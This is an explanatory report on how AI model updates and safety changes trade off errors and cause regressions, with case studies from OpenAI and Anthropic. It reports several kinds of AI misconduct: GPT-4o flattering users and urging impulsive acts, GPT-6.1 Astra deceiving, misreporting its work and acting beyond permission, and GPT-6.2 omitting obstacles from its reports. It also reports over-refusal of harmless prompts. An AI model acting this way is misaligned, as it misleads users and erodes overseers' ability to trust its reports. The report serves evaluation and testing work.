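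Net accuracy would not have shown much of this. A third method, which also retrained the model, lowered accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points, but Zhang found that it lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 mistakes. The size of the loss also depends on the questions. On 912 new questions about science diagrams, abstention training lost four correct answers and corrected five mistakes. All of these results come from a single training run of one small model.

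Changes not intended as abstention training can also shift this balance. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, giving them pages from an old copy of its wiki. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concerned features that only later pages describe. When the models could request up to two more rounds of pages, they admitted ignorance significantly less often in 30 of 40 configurations, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. That is a bad trade, but developers who tested only answerable questions would have seen a small improvement. Instructing models to answer only from the supplied pages had the opposite effect, making them decline many questions they could have answered.

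Some developers report no trade-off. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that abstention and accuracy on answerable questions rose together during training. This is possible if training makes a model better at separating questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, which reduces both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. But as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, a single score can't show which of two models abstains better if they answer different shares of the questions. A model can look more accurate because it answers fewer questions. Even a mediocre model might reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

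### Resisting hostile inputs

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such images and train the model to label them correctly. The resulting models resist more attacks but usually make more mistakes on ordinary images.

Papers on defences against adversarial attacks rarely report how many more ordinary images the defended models misclassify. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the defended models averaged 53.4% accuracy when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They averaged 87.5% on ordinary images, 7.6 percentage points below the ordinarily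 trained models. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the gap on ordinary images was 17.5 points.

These gaps are approximate because Bunzel took the comparison figures from published sources instead of retraining the models, and about half of those figures come from models with a similar design rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points. The newest model dates from 2024.

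One explanation for the lower accuracy on ordinary images is that models rely on faint patterns that help identify those images but that small changes can destroy. A model that learns to ignore these patterns loses useful information. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this explanation to Ilyas and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues showed that it is for some kinds of data, while *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether it is inherent in general.

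In practice, much of the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks comes from the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compared plain adversarial training with a new method, ARAFT, on models that identify where a photograph was taken. When both methods started from the same model, SuperVLAD, ARAFT reached 47.3% accuracy under attack and lost 4.6 points on ordinary photographs. Plain training lost 9.5 points on ordinary photographs after three passes through the data, and had lost 14.3 by the time it outperformed ARAFT under attack. It eventually reached 56.1% under attack, so a team that cared only about attacks might still choose it.

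### Who bears each error

The developers of the hypothetical filter can learn from testing that each extra catch brings 285 wrongful blocks, but not whether that trade is worthwhile. Refusing 285 honest customers to stop one fraudulent €40 refund claim would be absurd, but the same ratio may be reasonable for a filter that detects people trying to build biological weapons. Anthropic justified its very broad biology filter on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

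The two errors also harm different people. When a filter misses a request for help with a cyberattack, the victims may never have used the chatbot. When it raises a false alarm, it blocks a programmer fixing a bug or a nurse asking about a drug. False alarms also affect some users more than others. In one test by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

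Companies sometimes balance the two kinds of error differently for different groups of users. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI restricts practical information about weapons for teenagers even when a question "appears harmless". OpenAI has in effect decided that wrongly refusing a teenager's question matters less than missing a warning sign, which is a value judgment that test results could not settle.

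People can disagree about which refusals are errors. XSTest counts a refusal as wrong if the request is harmless. *Blind Refusal* argues that models should also help with some requests to break unjust or absurd rules. A tester has to choose a standard before counting errors, because the same refusal can pass under one and fail under the other.

Users can't object to a tradeoff they don't know about. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. After researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible, and admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

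## How often do model updates break what used to work?

Developers who lower a filter's threshold know which kind of error will increase, but when they replace a model with a newer version, they often know only that its average score has gone up. That score can rise even when the update breaks many cases that used to work, because each case it fixes offsets one it breaks.

Suppose the shop's supplier releases a new model, and the share of test cases that the assistant passes rises from 80% to 82%. The individual results might look like this:

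| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72% | 8% | 80% |
| Old version wrong | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

The 8% in the top row are negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In a suite of 300 cases, the update would have broken 24 and repaired 30. The same two scores could come from an update that broke nothing and repaired 2%, or from one that broke 18% and repaired 20%. Developers can only tell which of these happened by comparing the two versions case by case.

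Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) divide the number of flips by the number of test cases, which gives 8% here. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 10%. The shop can use the first figure to estimate what share of all its cases will get worse, and the second to estimate how likely a previously correct reply is to go wrong.

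The two rates can differ greatly if the old version was often wrong. Sheng and Lu compared Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) with Qwen 3 (8 billion) on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model failed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly. The rate is 29.3% by Sheng and Lu's definition, which counts only those 1,245 questions, and 12.2% as a share of all 3,000.

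Yan and colleagues also compare the flip rate with the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. For the table above, the expected rate is 80% × 18% = 14.4% of cases. The actual rate is 8%, which is 56% of that. They call this ratio the relative negative flip rate, and it allows a fairer comparison between updates whose models differ in accuracy.

### Retraining without improving anything

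Some negative flips come from chance in training. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would break 5.2% of cases without changing the accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker classifier, with one of these two still broke about 3% of cases.

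*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same in language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The study used BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Retraining it with a different random seed broke an average of 4.3% of cases across seven tasks and slightly lowered average accuracy. Moving to a version of BERT three times as large raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points but broke 4.6% of cases. On one task, with 40,000 test cases, the number of cases that update broke was eight times the net gain in correct answers.

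*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai et al., 2022) extended this work to tasks whose output is a whole structure, such as the grammatical analysis of a sentence. In its experiments, changing only the random seed broke at least 1.55% of cases. For some updates, about three in ten of the new model's errors were on cases the old model had got right. A team that retrains a model to fix one failure should therefore expect some breakage even if the fix itself has no side effects.

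### The GPT-4 drift study

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released under the same name. The model's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, according to Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the prime-number test contained only primes, so it could not show whether a model had lost an ability or only changed its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime". The researchers later added composite numbers, and the 84% and 51% scores come from that version. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an evenly mixed set, so the June model may have been giving the same answer almost every time. A developer whose product relied on the March answers would have had a problem either way, but the drop in score is poor evidence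 that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics in general.

### Separating real changes from chance

Most studies of negative flips run each case once on each version, so they can mistake chance variation for a real change.

Cacioli tried to separate the two by asking 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The questions covered physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a measure from psychotherapy research called the reliable change index. Therapists use it to check whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error could explain. For each question, the index is

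(*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>)/*S*

where *p* is the share of the ten runs that were correct and *S* is the standard error of the difference, which Cacioli estimated from how consistent the runs were. A question has reliably improved if the index is above 1.96, and reliably worsened if it is below −1.96.

Accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, from 44.9% to 47.7%. It reliably rose on 15.3% of the 2,000 questions and reliably fell on 12.7%. The other 72% did not reliably change, mostly because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Among the questions that did change, the median shift was nine answers in ten, so many went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, or the reverse. Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three subjects, while Llama 3.1 got worse only at physics. The 12.7% is close to the 12.2% that Sheng and Lu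 found for the same two models on the same test with a single run per question.

The preprint has several weaknesses, including a chance test that the losses did not pass. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many questions might change in each direction by chance, and used the 95th percentile, 299 questions, as the threshold. In the real data, 306 questions improved, just above the threshold, and 254 worsened, below it. But the shuffling probably tests only whether improvements outnumber losses, since tossing a coin for each of the 560 changed questions would also give a 95th percentile of about 299. The result therefore does little to show that the losses were due to chance. The size of the shifts is better evidence that many of the losses were real, since chance would hardly ever take a question from nine correct answers in ten to none.

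The figures for Llama are inconsistent. Cacioli gives the number of reliably changed questions as 426, but the counts of 321 improved and 270 worsened add up to 591.

The index also uses the same *S* for every question, although some questions produce much more varied answers than others. With the reported values of *S*, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, chance alone will produce a shift at least that large about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification and reports that even more changes counted as reliable when *S* varied with difficulty. The problem probably matters more for Llama, whose shifts were smaller.

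Cacioli also checked how well a single run at temperature zero would have detected the changes in the Llama pair. It missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions in this comparison (42%). Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. Cacioli's abstract describes the 25% as the share of unchanged questions wrongly flagged, but that share is only about 5%. Some of the disagreement may come from the difference in temperature and from errors in the index itself. Still, developers who run their suite once before and once after an update will probably miss many real changes and investigate others that never happened.

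### Predicting which cases will break

Negative flip rates vary too much for any single figure to reliably predict the effect of the next update. Sheng and Lu measured five updates on six tests, counting the share of cases the old version got right that the new version got wrong. The lowest rate was 2.6%, for Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on school mathematics. The highest was 55.2%, for an update of Mistral 7B on harder mathematics, even though the update raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The old Mistral had solved only 449 of the test's 5,000 problems, and the new one failed 248 of those, or about 5% of the whole test.

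Even a large improvement can introduce new failures. Gemma 2 was 35.6 points more accurate than Gemma 1.1 on school mathematics, but it failed 4.9% of the problems that Gemma 1.1 had solved.

The old model's confidence can help developers predict which answers an update will break, and so which cases to recheck, but it may not help on every kind of task. Sheng and Lu compared pairs of questions, one that broke and one that survived, and checked how often the old model had been less confident about the one that broke. On MMLU-Pro, this was true 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On a set of programming tasks, it was true only 44% to 64% of the time, though these figures are rough because each update broke only 10 to 17 programs.

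The new model's confidence did slightly better on MMLU-Pro, at 82% to 85%, but only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, presumably because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong. The lower figure is the relevant one for a team that wants to send risky messages back to the old model, because nobody has marked the old model's answers to live customer messages. None of Sheng and Lu's other signals worked best for every update either.

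### Gains on one test and losses on another

Programs are easier to judge than conversations because a tester can run them. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares two models on Python programming tasks. Each model writes ten programs per task. The tool tests them, looks for faults such as syntax errors, and measures their speed and memory use. The tasks came from HumanEval+, which has 164 short puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks closer to everyday programming.

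They studied three kinds of update: new releases, fine-tuning and merging. Merging combines the weights of several models, without access to the original training data, in the hope of combining their abilities. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of correct programs.

| Update | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama merged with Llama 2 | −18.7 | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder merged with two other coding models | +26.0 | +2.0 |
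| CodeLlama fine-tuned on the language Kotlin | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | +4.2 | −12.2 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | +3.5 | +11.4 |

Merging CodeLlama with Llama 2 also raised the share of programs with syntax errors on BigCodeBench by 30.8 percentage points. Abbassi and colleagues suggest this happened because Llama 2 is a general-purpose model not optimised for code, and they recommend merging only with models trained for coding. The successful DeepSeek-Coder merge fits this advice, but two merges are too few to establish a rule.

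A team that tested GPT-4o only on the puzzles would have seen an improvement over GPT-3.5-turbo. But on BigCodeBench, the share of programs that used something they had not imported or declared rose by 51.6 percentage points. Such a fault can stop a program from running even if its logic is correct, so part of GPT-4o's lower score may reflect missing lines that a programmer could easily add. Testing only for correctness can also miss other losses. GPT-4o-mini wrote more correct programs than GPT-4o, but its programs ran significantly slower on 80% of the puzzles.

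These figures are average differences, so when an update fixes some tasks and breaks others, they understate the number broken. They also depend on a reliable way to tell whether a program is correct. When Abbassi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the programs from CodeLlama and its Kotlin version, it identified only 40% of the incorrect ones. By its judgments, fine-tuning had made CodeLlama 3 points worse, while the tests showed a 2-point improvement.

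### Evidence from small models

Most of the evidence about individual cases comes from small models with published weights. Yan and colleagues studied image classifiers, Xie and colleagues used language models with a few hundred million parameters, and the two 2026 studies of language-model updates used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sheng and Lu left out closed models because the signals they use require access to a model's internal calculations. The results for GPT models are averages, and those models are now old.

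These studies therefore don't show what share of replies breaks when a supplier updates one of today's largest models. The share of cases that break can't exceed the new version's error rate, so a new version that makes very few mistakes on a task can't have broken much there. On tasks that are still difficult, that share could be high. The studies also don't measure what happens when developers edit a prompt, as the shop does when it adds a sentence to its assistant's instructions. Sheng and Lu leave this to future work.

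### Training a new version to agree with the old one

Developers who train their own models can reduce negative flips by penalising the new version for departing from the old one. The obvious method is distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, but it also encourages the new version to copy the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore developed focal distillation, which adds the following penalty to the ordinary training objective:

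Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*α* + *βc<sub>i</sub>*) *d<sub>i</sub>*

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance between the two models' outputs on training example *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 otherwise. Yan and colleagues set *α* to 1 and *β* to 5 in their main experiment, so the same distance was penalised six times as heavily on examples the old model had got right. Applying the penalty only to those examples worked much less well. They think the new model has to learn from all of the old model's behaviour before it can reproduce the old model's successes.

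A classifier can also start to misclassify examples it used to get right when developers teach it new categories, because the new categories leave less room between the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training and removes it afterwards. To classify old categories correctly despite the bonus, the model has to learn to separate them by a wider margin. The method also uses focal distillation from both the old model and a separately trained new one.

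The table compares ordinary training with compatibility training on ImageNet. Negative flips are a share of all the cases tested.

| Study and update | Negative flips, ordinary → compatible | Error rate, ordinary → compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: same network, retrained | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% |
| Yan and colleagues: larger network | 4.89% → 2.90% | 25.85% → 26.32% |
| Yan and colleagues: larger network, more data | 3.56% → 2.34% | 23.81% → 28.56% |
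| Ricci and colleagues: more categories | 9.15% → 6.09% | 32.88% → 32.76% |

In the second row, the new model breaks two fewer cases per hundred and makes about 0.5 more errors overall, which many teams would accept. In the third row, it breaks 1.2 fewer cases per hundred but makes almost five more errors, which cancels much of the benefit of updating. Ricci and colleagues avoided a loss of overall accuracy, but their method requires training an additional model and finding a suitable bonus for each dataset.

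An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained models, can reduce negative flips by averaging out some of the chance differences between the models. When Yan and colleagues used 16 networks for the old version and 16 for the new one, negative flips fell to 1.70% and overall accuracy improved. But each prediction required about 16 times as much computation, which they considered impractical for large systems.

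Xie and colleagues compared ensembles and distillation on BERT. When only the random seed changed, ensembles of five models cut negative flips by 55.9% on average, and distillation cut them by 30.6%. When the new model was also larger, ensembles cut them by 20.6% and distillation by 36.3%. They argue this is because an ensemble mainly removes random variation, while distillation can also bring a different kind of model closer to the old one.

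For larger language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) proposes a compatibility adapter. When a supplier releases a better base model, a team that has fine-tuned the old one would normally fine-tune the new one in the same way. Echterhoff and colleagues instead train an adapter for the new model, meant to keep its accuracy while staying as compatible as possible with the old fine-tuned version. According to Cacioli, this reduced negative flips by up to 40%, so most of them remained even in the best case.

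Compatibility training protects only the behaviour that developers build into the penalty. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that focal distillation, one such method, was not designed to prevent a loss of robustness. An updated classifier might keep its correct answers on ordinary photographs but become easier to fool with altered ones.

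The shop could not use these training methods on its rented model. It could keep the old version for as long as the supplier offers it, but that version would still fail on the 10% of cases that the new one fixes. Companies that own their models face a similar choice. Yan and colleagues observed that these companies seldom updated their models, despite steady improvements in research, because any change could break the software built around them.

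## Why did developers' own tests miss the new failures?

Companies test their models before releasing an update, often on far more cases than the shop's 300, but some updates still have faults that only users discover. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of such an incident, explaining what they wanted to improve, how they tested the update and what went wrong. Neither account includes the full test results, so outsiders can't check the explanations.

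### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to improve its default personality. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

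The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and more recent data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply with several differently weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These can be useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

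OpenAI's developers tested each change separately, then tested a model that combined them. They ran offline evaluations, which use stored prompts instead of live users, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and sensitive topics such as suicide. The developers also ran an A/B test, in which they gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. The small group seemed to like the update.

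None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch. This time, some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the test results were favourable.

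The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback and early usage had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI now says that releasing the update was a mistake and that it should have paid more attention to its expert testers. It doesn't report how often the same testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how strong a warning their unease was. Still, even a weak warning could have prompted someone to investigate before the launch.

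### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
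| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | A bug kept clearing it on every turn |
| Word limits in the instructions | April 16 to April 20 | Less verbose output | Coding quality fell |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. At the high setting, the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In Anthropic's own tests, this made the agent slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find and change. Most people still left it on medium, and Anthropic eventually restored the higher default. The tests had detected the loss of intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

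The second change contained an ordinary coding error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, that text leaves the cache and the model must process it again. Anthropic's engineers therefore wanted to remove old reasoning once, when the user returned, and keep all new reasoning from then on.

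Instead, the program removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model could lose even the reasoning behind its current work. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because the text kept changing, the cache also stopped working properly, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

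Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor, which helped it on hard problems. To reduce the output, Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. The instruction had a side effect, but Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the model.

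After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic immediately withdrew the word limits.

Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation, or say how many evaluations it ran and how much their scores normally vary. If it ran 20 evaluations with the usual 5% significance cutoff, it should expect one apparent change by chance. A drop on the same evaluation for both models is better evidence than a drop for one, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

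An engineer could in principle have found the caching error by reading the code. Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty change with access to all the relevant code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug. This was an easier test than ordinary code review because Anthropic already knew the change was faulty, and it didn't measure how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms about sound changes. No reviewer could have predicted from the wording of the length limit that it would lower performance on one evaluation by 3%.

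### No test for the affected behaviour

An evaluation of mathematics can't detect flattery, however many problems it contains. OpenAI had many tests, but doubling the size of every one would not have shown that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. Anthropic's gap was narrower. The evaluation that exposed the problem with the word limits measured something its engineers already cared about, but they didn't run it before release.

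Developers tend to test for the effects they expect. A team that wants shorter replies will check their length and whether the agent can still complete typical tasks. It has less reason to suspect that the text between tool calls helps the model solve hard problems, even though Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.7's verbosity made it smarter on them.

The safety tests for GPT-4o had a similar gap. They mostly covered misuse by people with bad intentions, but a sycophantic model can harm an ordinary user who asks for advice in good faith. OpenAI had evaluations for some kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but had used them more to track general progress than to block releases.

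### A measure that rewarded the fault

Unlike most test suites, the A/B test involved real users asking their own questions. But it had a poor oracle, or way of judging whether replies were good. OpenAI relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. If people like replies that flatter them, a more flattering version scores better on these signals. Testing ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the fault.

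The A/B test also had much the same weakness as the training, because OpenAI relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for both. A model that had learned to get good ratings by flattering users would therefore tend to do well in the test.

Timing also made the ratings less reliable. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly promises a customer a refund. She may click thumbs-up at once and discover the mistake a week later, after the developers have counted her as satisfied.

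Usage figures can be misleading in the same way. After Anthropic showed Claude Code users how to change the effort level, most stayed on medium, though complaints continued. They may have left the setting alone out of habit rather than because they approved of it.

### Separate tests for combined changes

Several changes can each look harmless but cause a failure together. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan, and the main reward signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one. Each of three planned changes shifts the scores by 0.8 points in favour of the flattering reply. The candid reply still scores 1.2 points higher after any one change, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.4 points ahead, and training starts to favour it.

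These numbers are invented and real training is more gradual, but they show why even a perfect test for sycophancy could still have missed the problem if developers had applied it only to each change separately. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own. But separate testing can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. Those tests could have revealed the problem if one had measured sycophancy.

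According to Anthropic, Claude Code's word limits also caused problems in combination with other changes to the instructions. Its engineers removed one line at a time from the full instructions, so they could see what each line did alongside the others. If they had instead added the same line to nearly empty instructions, they might have found no effect.

### A test version unlike the public one

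Many of Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Code built for trying out new features. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder for its engineers to reproduce the caching bug. One changed how messages queued on the server and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of public builds failed to show it.

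The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A typical automated test opens a new session, gives the agent a task and checks the result, so the session is never idle that long. Anyone who tested the same model through Anthropic's programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products, would have found nothing wrong either, because none of the three changes affected the API.

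A team can therefore test the right model without testing the product. Besides the model, the shop's assistant includes the instructions, the order database, the saved conversation and the code that decides what to send to the model. An error in any of these can make the model's replies worse.

### Variation that hid the change

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Some people are always dissatisfied with a coding agent, and even without a bug, a language model sometimes fails to use earlier information or calls an odd tool. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's own use of the program nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic took more than a week to find and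 confirm the cause of the caching bug.

An average can make a serious fault look small. Suppose 10% of coding sessions normally go badly, and a bug raises this to 30% in the 5% of sessions that have been idle. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%. If it often moves by a point from week to week, nobody will notice the bug, although the failure rate has tripled for the people affected.

Small drops in the pass rate are also hard to detect with a test suite. If a change lowers the true pass rate of the shop's assistant from 80% to 77%, and its developers run 300 independent cases before the change and another 300 after, the new version will score at least as well as the old one about one time in five. Anthropic doesn't say whether this kind of noise helped hide the effect of the word limits.

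For the caching bug, engineers could have avoided this noise by checking what the program sent to the model instead of judging the model's replies. The text sent after an idle hour either contains the new reasoning or doesn't, so an ordinary test could have detected the bug in one run, as long as nothing else in the test version suppressed it. User complaints led Anthropic to all three problems, and it particularly credits users who posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

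### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often testing fails. They leave out faults that nobody noticed or that companies didn't disclose, and companies have little reason to announce that a test worked. They also can't show which of these causes is most common, because both accounts come from large companies whose many users quickly complain in public.

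In September 2026, however, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, because of its own tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

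Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. The model would therefore probably have scored better than its predecessor on a test suite that measured only completed tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had detected the regression but still planned to investigate its cause.

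OpenAI was better prepared for this fault than it had been for GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it already had tests for this kind of behaviour and recent results to compare with. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month for the previous model, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, including tests of deception in coding and of the model's behaviour when its search tool is broken. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original news report did not name them. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that they were the ones on the card.

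After the GPT-4o incident, the company also promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It shelved GPT-6.1, which Jain told reporters "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Since the public never used the model, nobody outside OpenAI can check how much harm the decision prevented.

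OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's tests had found regressions in this model too. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Early tests also showed that it was easier to trick into breaking its rules, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests it refuses. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the omissions when it released the model.

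So OpenAI withheld one model partly because it misreported its work, then released the next despite a similar problem that sounded milder. Both decisions may be right, since the second model did well on most other tests, but they depended on how much misreporting OpenAI would accept. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company should not be responsible for that decision.

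## How should regression tests be built when outputs vary?

Suppose the shop's developers want to add a sentence to the assistant's instructions that forbids refunds after 30 days, and they need to know whether it makes anything else worse. They could follow this procedure:

1. Before running anything, write down how large a drop would block the release, both overall and in each important group of cases.
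2. Record the version of everything that can affect a reply, and change only the new sentence.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same cases over the same few hours, several times per case.
4. Compare the results case by case, then group by group.
5. Read some of the replies behind any apparent change, in case the tests judged them wrongly.
6. Repeat the comparison on cases that nobody looked at while writing the sentence.

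Ordinary regression tests check whether a case passed. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a testing method for AI agents, argues that developers should instead check whether it passes with sufficient probability. It adds that several popular tools measure how good an agent is but don't check whether it has become worse.

### Holding everything else constant

The shop's record should cover the model version, temperature, instructions, tools, policy documents and the code that runs the tests. Zhou points out that some of these can change without any visible edit to the product's code.

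The developers should also rerun the old version instead of reusing last month's results. If the supplier has quietly changed something since then, developers who rely on the old results would attribute the effects of that change to the new sentence. Running the two versions alternately exposes both to the same conditions.

Changing one thing at a time is harder when the model is new, because the best instructions for one model may work poorly with the next. Ma and colleagues tried four prompts on successive versions of GPT-3.5. In one update, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. The shop could therefore test the new model with the old instructions, to see the effect of changing the model, and then with revised instructions, to see how much of any loss they recover.

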